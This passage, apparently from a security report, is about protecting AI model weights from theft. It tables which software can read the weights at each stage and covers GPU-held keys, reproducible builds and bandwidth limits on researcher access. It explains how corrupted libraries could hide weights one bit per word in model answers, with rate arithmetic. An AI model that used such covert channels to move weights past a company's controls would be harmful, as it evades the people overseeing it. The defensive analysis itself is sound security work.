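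Following the weights through the system shows which software can read them:

| Stage | Software involved | Can that software read the weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypted file in storage | Storage and network programs | No |
| Decryption on the main processor | Loader and its operating system | Yes |
| Transfer to the GPU | NVIDIA's driver | Usually, because it encrypts the data for the GPU |
| Calculation on the GPU | Firmware, cuBLAS, cuDNN and the company's GPU code | Yes |
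| Sending the answer | Programs that handle text | No, unless other code has hidden weights in the answer |

The driver could move outside the boundary. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a design where only the GPU holds the decryption key, and the main processor passes along encrypted data it can't read. Thiergart and colleagues want future AI chips to work similarly, without relying on the main processor for protection. They note that Blackwell's memory isolation still depends on a trusted execution environment on the main processor.

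The libraries that multiply the weights can't move outside, because they need the unencrypted values. Methods for calculating with encrypted numbers exist, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic judge them too immature for AI models of useful size and speed. Any rule that covers all weight-reading code therefore has to cover cuBLAS if the company uses it.

A company can still limit what those libraries do with the weights. A matrix routine normally has no network access, so stolen weights would have to leave through the model's answers or with help from another program. The company could let GPU code write only to certain areas of memory and have a small program, rebuilt by all three builders, pass on nothing but text. Approving each operation separately isn't enough because, as Thiergart and colleagues warn, an attacker could combine individually harmless operations to get data out. They suggest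 having the firmware check the order of operations, or joining operations into larger units that experts have checked as a whole.

Even text can carry hidden data. Suppose a model's weights take up a terabyte and a corrupted library hides one bit of them in each word of the model's answers. An attacker whose accounts receive 10 million words a day would need about 2,200 years to collect all the weights, but one who could read every answer from a service that produces 100 billion words a day would need only 80 days. Limiting the text channel is therefore a strong defence against an ordinary customer, but a much weaker one against a state that has also broken into the company's network.

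Researchers' code needs separate treatment because they may change it several times a day. RAND describes an interface that lets researchers run any code on the weights but take out only 400 kilobytes an hour, or about 3.5 gigabytes a year. At that rate, a corrupted research program could read the weights but would take centuries to send out a terabyte of them, so the company could reasonably let one builder compile it. The equipment that enforces the limit would then need the three builders.

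A public service has to send out far more data than that, so its builds matter more. A practical first step would be to use outside builders for the loader, the key services and the program that filters answers. The company could then add the open parts of its serving stack and replace NVIDIA's closed libraries where the loss of speed is acceptable. It would still depend on NVIDIA's compiler and firmware until NVIDIA let others repeat those builds or the company changed its chips.
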